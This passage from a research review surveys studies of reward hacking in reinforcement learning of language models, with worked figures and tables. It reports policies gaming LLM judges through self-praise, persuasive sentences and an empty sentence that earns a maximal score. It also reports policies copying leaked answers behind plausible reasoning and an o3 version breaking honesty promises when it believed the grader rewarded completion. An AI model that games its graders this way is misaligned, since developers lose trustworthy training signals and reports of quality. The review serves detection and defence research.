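Wang and colleagues studied the question in a setting closer to ordinary LLM judges. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds a known bonus to a judge's score when a response has a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases that bless the reader, and explicit self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (prompts with detailed instructions) and HealthBench (health questions), for a total of eight settings, each with a bonus of 0.5.

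The policy hacked the judge in six of the settings. It did not learn to bless the reader on VerInstruct or to use the format on HealthBench, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these behaviours were too rare there. They date the start of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature pass their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result.

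To explain the timing, they used the first 60 steps to calculate how the feature was related to success, meaning a score above 0.5 before the bonus. Their measure is an odds ratio. If 30% of successful responses and 20% of unsuccessful ones contain the feature, it is

(0.30 / 0.70) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 1.71.

A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means that the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses.

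| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Policies generally found a feature sooner if it had a higher odds ratio. Although each exploit was designed to be independent of the truth, how soon the policy found it still seems to have depended on its relation to quality. GRPO reinforces whole responses, so a feature that often appears in good ones becomes more common along with them, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus.

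Six data points are weak evidence for this. The rank correlation is −0.83, and a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 6% of the time with six unrelated pairs. Only two odds ratios exceed 1, both barely, so the data mainly suggest that policies were slow to find features associated with bad answers. Self-praise and particular words each account for two of the six points, and all six come from one small model. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how often a feature appears, which Wang and colleagues use to explain the two settings without hacking.

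Once the policy had found a feature, its use usually spread by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format, which the untrained policy could produce only 66% of the time when asked, compared with 95% or more for the other features. A larger bonus did not make it spread faster.

### When a sign of quality stops being one

Lv and colleagues provide a clearer example of a feature that at first indicates quality and later stops indicating it. They collected about 40 phrases, such as "we know that", which were common in the responses of a model trained with correct rewards. They then trained a new policy with a reward that counted these phrases and penalized repetition but did not depend on the answer.

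The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to 70.2%, almost as high as with correct rewards, and then fell. The policy had learned to revisit its reasoning so many times that it reached the length limit before giving a final answer. In one example, it did this after finding the correct solution. Although the reward never depended on the answer, accuracy rose with it for a while. A developer who tested the policy when its accuracy peaked could have concluded that the reward was sound.

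### Finding the start of hacking from training logs

Since CHERRL records the bonus separately, Wang and colleagues could also test whether an AI agent can tell when hacking began. Their agent sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from a training run, but not the bonus, and it doesn't need the correct answers. It compares early and late responses, guesses which feature the policy is exploiting, measures how common that feature is over time, and narrows down the training step at which its frequency rose sharply.

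The best version of the agent found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the run with the format bonus, where hacking developed gradually and the agent placed the start 82 steps late. General-purpose coding agents also found hacking in every run but were less accurate about when it began. A monitor that examined each step in isolation missed hacking in three of the six runs. A single self-praising response may not look suspicious until it is compared with earlier ones. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure false alarms.

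### Learning what graders reward from documents

In all these experiments, the policy has to produce a feature before training can reinforce it. A model might instead read about what graders reward and act on that information. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring responses higher for unnecessary decimal places or film recommendations. They then used DPO to train the model to exploit 46 of the biases, and removed every example in which any of five others was relevant.

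The DPO training also made the model exploit those five biases more often. It had never been rewarded for this, so trial and error cannot explain the increase. The model seems to have learned more generally to do whatever the documents said reward models rate highly. Fine-tuning it only to imitate high-reward responses did not generalize in this way.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to such beliefs. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training for capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on synthetic documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and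 the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers used training documents because a model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt or recognize it as a test.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty |
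|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted otherwise. Its rate of 87% was close to its rate before fine-tuning, so the documents affected its behaviour mainly when they described a grader that rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that just reading about honesty made it more honest, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

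They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, before and after other researchers trained it to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. Experience with one exploit may therefore make a model more likely to use others that it has only read about. If so, when a policy has evidence that graders reward a feature, the feature's rarity in early responses is weaker protection against the policy learning to exploit it.

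## Can measuring sensitivity to the truth separate hacking from improvement?

Reward rises both when a policy finds an exploit and when it learns the task. A developer who has the correct answers to some questions can try to tell the two apart by measuring how much the policy's answers, the grader's scores or the effect of a single feature depend on the truth. Each measurement can mislead, either by flagging real learning as hacking or by missing an exploit.

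### Accuracy beside the score

The simplest test is to plot the reward alongside accuracy, as measured by a held-out answer check. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using a process reward model as the only source of reward.

With a Skywork model as the grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 3% to 4%. With a Qwen model as the grader, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence got the maximum reward because the Qwen grader checks for wrong steps and scores a solution by its worst step, and the sentence contained no wrong steps.

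When reward and accuracy move this far apart, the chart is enough to identify hacking. More often both rise by different amounts, and the chart can't show what caused the extra rise in reward. The comparison is also easier for judges than for reward models. The share of responses a judge accepts is on the same scale as accuracy, but nobody knows how much accuracy should rise when a reward model's score rises by three points.

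### A false alarm

A developer can also track how well the grader distinguishes correct from incorrect answers among the policy's latest responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, since rates measured on a fixed set of responses may no longer apply. Either hacking or genuine improvement can make the grader worse at this distinction.

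Suppose a policy answers 200 questions and gets 100 right. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers. Of the 100 wrong answers, 50 are blatantly wrong and the judge accepts 10% of them, while the other 50 are subtly wrong and it accepts 80%. The policy then learns to answer correctly the 50 questions it had gotten blatantly wrong.

| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90 of 100 | 135 of 150 |
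| Blatant errors accepted | 5 of 50 | none left |
| Subtle errors accepted | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| False-positive rate | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Share accepted | 0.675 | 0.875 |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.175 | 0.125 |

The judge treats each kind of answer exactly as it did before, but its discrimination collapses because the only errors left are the ones it was always bad at spotting. Meanwhile, the judge–truth gap narrows because there are fewer wrong answers to accept. The loss of discrimination suggests hacking, while the narrowing gap suggests improvement, so we need accuracy to tell which has happened. Accuracy rises by 25 points here, whereas in Zhou's self-play runs the held-out check showed no gain while discrimination disappeared.

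Real judges can similarly accept a much larger share of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's, even when neither model was trained against them. Gupta and Joshi take this as a hint that a grader's errors change as a policy improves, but note that nobody has measured this change directly during reinforcement learning.

The fall in discrimination in the example still matters. Before learning, 67% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 50% of all answers. Afterwards the figures are 77% and 75%, so an accepted answer is only slightly more likely to be correct than an average one. The average difference in GRPO weight between a correct and a wrong answer falls from 0.96 to 0.30, by the formula given earlier for random errors. The policy has not hacked the judge, but it will learn little from further training against this judge, which also rewards it for making its remaining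 errors more subtle.

Grading a fixed set of responses avoids the false alarm. If the developer gives the judge the original 200 answers again, the discrimination is still 0.45. But an unchanged judge will return much the same verdicts on those answers even if the policy has since learned to exploit it. A fixed set can therefore reveal only changes in the grader, which is useful when developers train the grader too, as DeepSeek does.

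One compromise is to sort the errors by kind and compare acceptance rates within each kind. In the example, these rates stay at 10% and 80% throughout. If the policy had learned a persuasive phrase instead, the judge might start accepting 60% of blatant errors. The developer has to define the kinds without using the judge, for example by the size of the numerical mistake or the step where it occurs.

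### A miss

Discrimination can also stay perfect while a policy exploits the grader. Suppose the score is

score = c + 0.5 × f,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f is 1 if the response has some stylistic feature. At first the policy is right half the time and never uses the feature, so correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0 and the average is 0.5. Training then spreads the feature to every response. Correct answers now score 1.5, wrong answers score 0.5 and the average is 1.0.

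The average score has doubled while accuracy has stayed at 50%, but both before and after, a correct answer scores exactly 1 point higher than a wrong one and the correlation between score and correctness is 1. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would therefore see no change in either measure. In between, the correlation dips to about 0.89 when half of the responses have the feature (assuming that right and wrong answers have it equally often). If the developer turned the scores into verdicts, the result would depend on the cut-off, as in the earlier example of a judge that scores answers out of 10.

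Measuring accuracy alongside the score reveals this case immediately, because in this formula the score without the feature equals accuracy. With a real reward model, the developer would see the score rise while accuracy stayed flat, but would still have to find out what the policy was being rewarded for.

### Rewording the response

One test is to change the style of a response, keep its answer and grade it again. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. Before rewording, the Skywork grader had given the starting policy's solutions an average of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641. Rewording lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

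The researchers attribute this 43% to style, in contrast to genuine improvement in reasoning. Most of the other 57%, which survived rewording, must also have been undeserved, though the contrast may suggest otherwise, because accuracy on the training problems stayed at 4% or below. The researchers describe the trained policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed, and rewording a solution changes neither quality.

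The 43% style share is also uncertain, because they report no result for reworded solutions from the starting policy. Rewording may slightly lower any solution's score, regardless of training. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, it lowered the scores of a larger Skywork model by 0.02 on average. Subtracting a loss of that size would reduce the style share to about 38%. The rewriter may also fix or introduce mathematical errors, which was also a problem with Su's reformatting test.

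That separate test included edits that ought to lower a score. The table shows the average change in score after each edit, for the 7-billion-parameter versions of both graders.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the solution wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

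By these figures the Qwen grader is close to ideal, since style doesn't affect its scores and errors lower them sharply. It also withstood a direct attack in which the researchers searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, these tokens raised a small Skywork grader's average from 0.305 to 0.924 but slightly lowered Qwen's. Yet the policy trained with Qwen as its grader earned a perfect score with one empty sentence. The tests had all started from complete solutions, which the policy had stopped writing. Measuring a grader's sensitivity to the truth on one kind of response is therefore little guide to how it will score responses that only training would produce.

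### Crossing the exploit with the answer

Rewording answers shows whether style affects the score, but not whether it helps right and wrong answers equally. To test this, a developer needs four groups of responses: right and wrong answers, each with and without the suspected exploit. The developer takes a fixed set of the policy's own answers, uses a program to add the exploit so that nothing else changes, and compares how much the scores rise for right and wrong answers.

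| Gain for right answers | Gain for wrong answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Equally large | The grader rewards the feature itself |
| Small | Large | The feature hides errors |
| Large | Small | The feature helps the grader recognise sound work |
| None | None | The feature is harmless on these responses |

Only the first row fits the definition of a truth-independent exploit. Testing for one takes a lot of data, because the developer has to show that the feature raises the scores of right and wrong answers equally. Suppose the feature's effect varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the developer grades 200 right and 200 wrong answers. The average gain across all 400 then has a standard error of 0.025, but the difference between the gains for right and wrong answers has a standard error of 0.05. Estimating that difference to within 0.02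 points, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 10,000 responses.

The nearest existing experiment is by Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes to up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks. They added one persuasive sentence to each solution and asked 14 judges to score it from 0 to 5 without a reference answer. One kind of sentence said that the judge had given similar solutions high marks before (consistency). Others asked for fairness in return for the writer's effort (reciprocity), cited a mathematics expert (authority), said that 93% of people agreed (majority), or mentioned difficult circumstances (pity). The table gives the average change in score across the six benchmarks for four of the judges, calculated from the published scores.

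| Added sentence | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original score) | 4.15 | 3.51 | 3.38 | 3.05 |
| Consistency | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Reciprocity | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Authority | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Majority | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| Pity | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The researchers conclude that every judge is vulnerable. Each judge is vulnerable to at least one of the sentences, but the effects are small. GPT-4o gave solutions lower scores when they claimed popular support, so training a policy against GPT-4o would tend to discourage that sentence.

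The experiment covers only half of the design, because all the solutions contained mistakes. If the appeal to consistency had raised the scores of correct solutions just as much, it would be an exploit that works whether or not the solution is correct, whereas if it had not raised them at all, it would be a way of covering up mistakes. Fein and colleagues' test of length had the opposite gap, with long correct solutions but no long wrong ones. Testing the appeal on correct solutions would need some care, because a judge that already gives them nearly 5 out of 5 has little room to raise their scores. A neutral sentence would also be a useful control, to separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of adding any text.

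The judge's prompt covered clarity, completeness and precision as well as correctness, so a wrong solution could deserve some of its 3 or 4 points, but mentioning an expert did not justify a higher score.

Hwang and colleagues also tested sentences in pairs. With Qwen2.5-14B as judge, the appeal to consistency alone added 0.08 points, and a claim that the solution matched the judge's identity as a logical model added 0.05. Together they added 0.27, about twice the sum of their separate effects. A policy can combine several features during training, so testing them one at a time may underestimate the reward it can gain. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some sentences but not others, and asking it to reason first tended to make the problem worse.

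### Right answers that the policy didn't work out

All of these tests use the correct answer as the standard, so they can't detect a policy that reaches it by cheating. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) created such a case by hiding the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt as a problem number. The trained policy copied the number and wrote plausible reasoning that ended with it. The checker was right to accept these answers, so accuracy rose with reward and discrimination was perfect.

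The researchers replaced the leaked number with a wrong one to find out which answers depended on it. If the policy then failed, they counted its original answer as a hack. This test is stricter than removing the number, because a policy that could solve the problem without the number might still follow a wrong one.

A developer can run that check only after finding the leak. The researchers therefore designed TRACE, a detector that doesn't require knowing about the leak. TRACE cuts the policy's reasoning short at various points, forces an answer each time and records how often that answer earns the reward. A policy that is working the problem out usually needs most of its reasoning, while one that has copied the answer can give it almost immediately. TRACE flags a response that earns the reward earlier in its reasoning than the untrained policy's responses typically did.

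In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE scored close to 1.0 on F1, a measure that combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems with leaked solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a model reading the reasoning scored below 0.1. TRACE could presumably raise a false alarm when a policy reaches the right answer early through real skill.

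Guessing is a more ordinary way to be right without solving the problem. If a policy can solve 30% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 44% right, and about a third of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, using logic puzzles from a law school admission test. The policy learned to choose correct options with invalid reasoning, so its training accuracy rose steeply while its accuracy on new puzzles did not.

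The GRIFT detector computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely, compresses that change into a short list of numbers, and uses those numbers to sort the responses into two clusters. A reviewer then reads 16 examples from each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks. On the logic puzzles, GRIFT's F1 was about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a model that reads the reasoning. GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because its clustering method tends to produce clusters of similar size. GPT-5 labelled which puzzle responses were hacks, so these F1 scores measure agreement with another learned grader.

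Whether a lucky or copied answer is a grading error depends on what the developer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. They describe a benchmark where models should infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only whether each example gets the right label. Models trained against it listed the labels instead of finding the rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Testing on new questions without the leak or shortcut exposes most of these policies, so held-out questions should differ from the training questions in more than wording.

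### Better answers that are no more correct

The opposite problem arises when a response has improved but its answer hasn't changed. A clearer explanation is worth more to a student whether or not the final answer is right. If a grader gives it two extra points in both cases, the four-group design shows equal gains for right and wrong answers, which is the same pattern a truth-independent exploit produces. The design therefore can't distinguish a deserved reward for clarity from an exploit.

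A separate measurement of clarity could settle this. Clear writing should make mistakes easier to find, so readers should reject a wrong solution more often when it is written more clearly. Persuasive writing should make them reject it less often, as in Wen and colleagues' study, where people approved more of the wrong answers after the model was trained. A developer could therefore give readers the original and rewritten versions and compare how well readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones in each. This test can only detect improvements that help a reader check an answer. Warmth in a reply to a grieving user may also be a real improvement, but a test based on correctness can't detect it.

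### Accuracy gains from meaningless rewards

The random-reward result mentioned earlier shows that accuracy can rise even when the reward contains no information about the truth. The tests also assume that this cannot happen. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with five different rewards, then measured the change in accuracy on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
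|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The coin-toss reward has zero discrimination, and the reward for wrong answers has negative discrimination. A developer who saw only the accuracy curves might have thought either reward was sound. The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data was collected. There, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The meaningless rewards also produced little improvement in Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse.

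Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with any of the meaningless rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. But if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points, about half the gain from the coin toss.

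In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could strengthen a model's existing habits. GRPO limits how far an update can change each token's probability, in proportion to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.8 can rise by 0.16, while a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do.

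Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, think the model was mostly remembering the benchmark. Besides completing the text of many MATH-500 problems, it correctly answered 53.6% of them after seeing only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, its rate was 2.0%. They also found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained model's accuracy, so much of the apparent gain only restored what the model could do without that format. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic, rewarding correct answers steadily improved it, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

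Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They calculate that the limit on updates is too weak to act as a learning signal, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They argue that an accurate model suffers less from random rewards because it produces fewer wrong answers for those rewards to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer the latest explanation in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, which puts more weight on the model being trained. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later phase with more carefully selected data. Both versions learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs. The test problems were synthetic, so the models could not have memorised them.

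| Version that wrote the responses | Version that learned | Starting accuracy | Best of 16 runs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 points |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 points |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 points |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set of responses, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. The best run took a later checkpoint from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run passed 23% without it. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability that the model already has but seldom uses.

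Choosing the best of 16 runs requires the correct answers, so the 80% result depends partly on information about the truth and exaggerates what random rewards achieve. The average gains are a fairer guide, and they were small. Large gains in only a few runs fit the instability that Wu and colleagues observed. Memorisation, the chat format and unused ability could all have contributed to the original result, but researchers still disagree about how much each contributed.

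Developers can address this with a control run. Gupta and Joshi recommend training the same policy with random rewards and with format rewards, and testing more than one family of models on problems newer than the models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the random-reward run would have shown that rewarding correct answers raised the score only 7.7 points more than rewarding at random.

### Why the answer requires causal knowledge

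Economists and computer scientists encountered a version of this problem before anyone trained language models against judges. A lender that scores applicants gives them a reason to change whatever raises the score. Some changes, such as paying off a debt, make an applicant more likely to repay the loan, while others only make the applicant look better. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), Miller, Milli and Hardt define improvement as changing something that causes the outcome of interest, and gaming as changing the score without affecting that outcome. They prove that any general method for designing scores that encourage improvement must also solve a causal inference problem, because one could use it to find which features cause the outcome.

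The same difficulty applies to a policy and its grader. Suppose 80% of a policy's correct solutions include a line checking the result, but only 30% of its wrong ones do. Writing the check may help the policy catch its mistakes, or the policy may add a check only when the problem is easy and the solution has gone smoothly. The stored responses would look the same in both cases. Rewarding the check would make the policy more accurate in the first case, but in the second it would lead the policy to add checks to wrong solutions, making them look more reliable.

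Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reach a similar view in *EvalSafetyGap* after surveying 373 studies. They argue that symptoms such as a falling true score can suggest why a proxy has failed, but that identifying the cause requires evidence of the mechanism.

The theorem leaves room for progress because experiments can supply causal knowledge, and they are much easier to run on a language model than on loan applicants. Two experiments are needed. The first, the four-group design, changes a feature while holding the answer fixed and measures the effect on the score. The second makes the policy produce the feature and measures the effect on accuracy. Shao and colleagues ran the second experiment for code, and found that prompting or training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason in code more often raised its accuracy. A feature that raises the score with the answer fixed, but does not raise accuracy when the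 policy adopts it, is an exploit unless it improves the response in some other way. A feature can also raise both the score and accuracy, and its effect may change with the amount, as it did with the reasoning phrases that Lv and colleagues rewarded.

### What each test allows a developer to conclude

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy beside the score, on new questions | Whether the policy has become more accurate | Why the score rose |
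| Discrimination on the policy's latest responses | Whether the grader can still guide training | Whether the policy exploited the grader or ran out of obvious mistakes |
| Discrimination on a fixed set | Whether the grader has changed | What the policy has learned |
| Rewording with the answer fixed | How much of the score depends on wording | Whether the policy earned the rest |
| Right and wrong answers, with and without a feature | Whether the grader rewards the feature regardless of the truth | Whether the feature deserves credit, and whether training will find it |
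| Replacing a leaked answer with a wrong one | Whether correct answers depend on the leak | Leaks that nobody has noticed |
| A control run with random rewards | How much of the gain needed the grader's information | Where the rest of the gain came from |
| Making the policy produce a feature | Whether the feature helps it find correct answers | Whether the grader overpays for the feature |

Rewording is the only one of these that a developer can carry out without knowing any correct answers.

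## What can stand in for the truth in open-ended tasks?

Medical advice, essays and research summaries have no answer key, so developers can't use a held-out answer check to tell hacking from improvement. Instead, they usually compare the grader's score with a stronger judge's verdict. Some researchers use the policy's own probabilities, or measure how much separate responses to the same task have in common. All these substitutes make mistakes too, and a policy can learn to exploit some of them.

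### Turning a checklist into a reward

A rubric reward replaces one overall judgment with many small ones. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and a judge decides which of them the response meets. If every weight is positive, the reward is

Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge accepts that criterion and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for a question about fever gives 5 points for listing warning signs, 3 for a safe dose and 2 for advising fluids. A response that earns credit for the warning signs and the fluids gets a reward of 0.7.

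This reward can go wrong when the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, or when the criteria leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

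Their reference was a panel of three larger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained policy's responses, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy every 25 training steps and identified the criteria the grader had newly credited since the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria are worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 40, the rate is 40%.

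| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The problem persisted in larger policies. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine under the weak grader again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The exploitation rate can rise even when the policy isn't hacking more. Suppose the policy gains 60 points of deserved credit and 40 of undeserved credit in one period, then 20 and 40 in a later one. The rate rises from 40% to 67%, but only because the policy has less left to learn and so gains less deserved credit.

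An outside test gives better evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which had no other part in the experiment, graded the responses. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

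The panel's accuracy is less certain. Medical experts had judged about 3,200 criteria on another set of responses, and the researchers compared each model's judgments with theirs using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong grader 80.2 and the weak grader 76.3. Since the panel members matched the experts only about as well as the strong grader did on these responses, some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes. But the rate also leaves out any error that even one panel member shares with the grader, because the panel had to be unanimous.

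### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each one, then had a smaller model sort the explanations into types. The hypothetical examples below use a criterion that requires a response to name drowsiness and nausea as side effects.

| Type of error | Share | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names only drowsiness |
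| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Names nausea and advises against driving |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Mentions that the drug has side effects |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Loose matching seems especially easy to exploit, because a general remark about side effects could earn credit on questions about many drugs.

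### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for flaws in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the policy trained in the strong-grader medical run with the starting model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, it rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

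The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria on errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses in this run became 2.8 times as long. Under these rubrics, a policy can gain points by adding material and loses few if the material is wrong or irrelevant.

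However, the judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions, which were in effect a second rubric that penalized what the first one ignored. They had to score conciseness and relevance, and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate response. They also had to score factual correctness by the number of errors rather than the error rate, giving a 5 for one or two errors, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more. A response nearly three times as long would therefore lose points even if the same share of its claims were false. The extra false claims could still harm a patient, but no people compared the two sets of responses.

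A rubric can also reward a false statement directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics written by language models for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question called for a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave 0.0% full marks on one criterion, reasoning that no trials meant no effect. An answer of 0.0% then scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

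Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write answers to exploit rubrics written by 11 models. An answer that broke the rules of evidence scored at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. These rates also depend heavily on how violations are checked, and on a harder set of 45 tasks, changing only the setup of the checking model moved the rate for one model's rubrics from 33% to 76%. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training by simulating how a policy would exploit each rubric.

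### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Calling three large models for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they have the policy write ten responses to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. They then compute the average log-probability the policy assigns to the tokens of those responses, with and without the rubric in the prompt. The gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it.

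Suppose the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. A gap closer to zero means the policy writes more as it would if given the rubric.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so it didn't help decide when to stop. Stopping late lowered the panel reward only modestly, though. For three sizes of policy trained on medicine with the weak grader, the checkpoint with the highest training reward had a panel reward 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, while the checkpoint chosen by the gap was at most 0.13% below.

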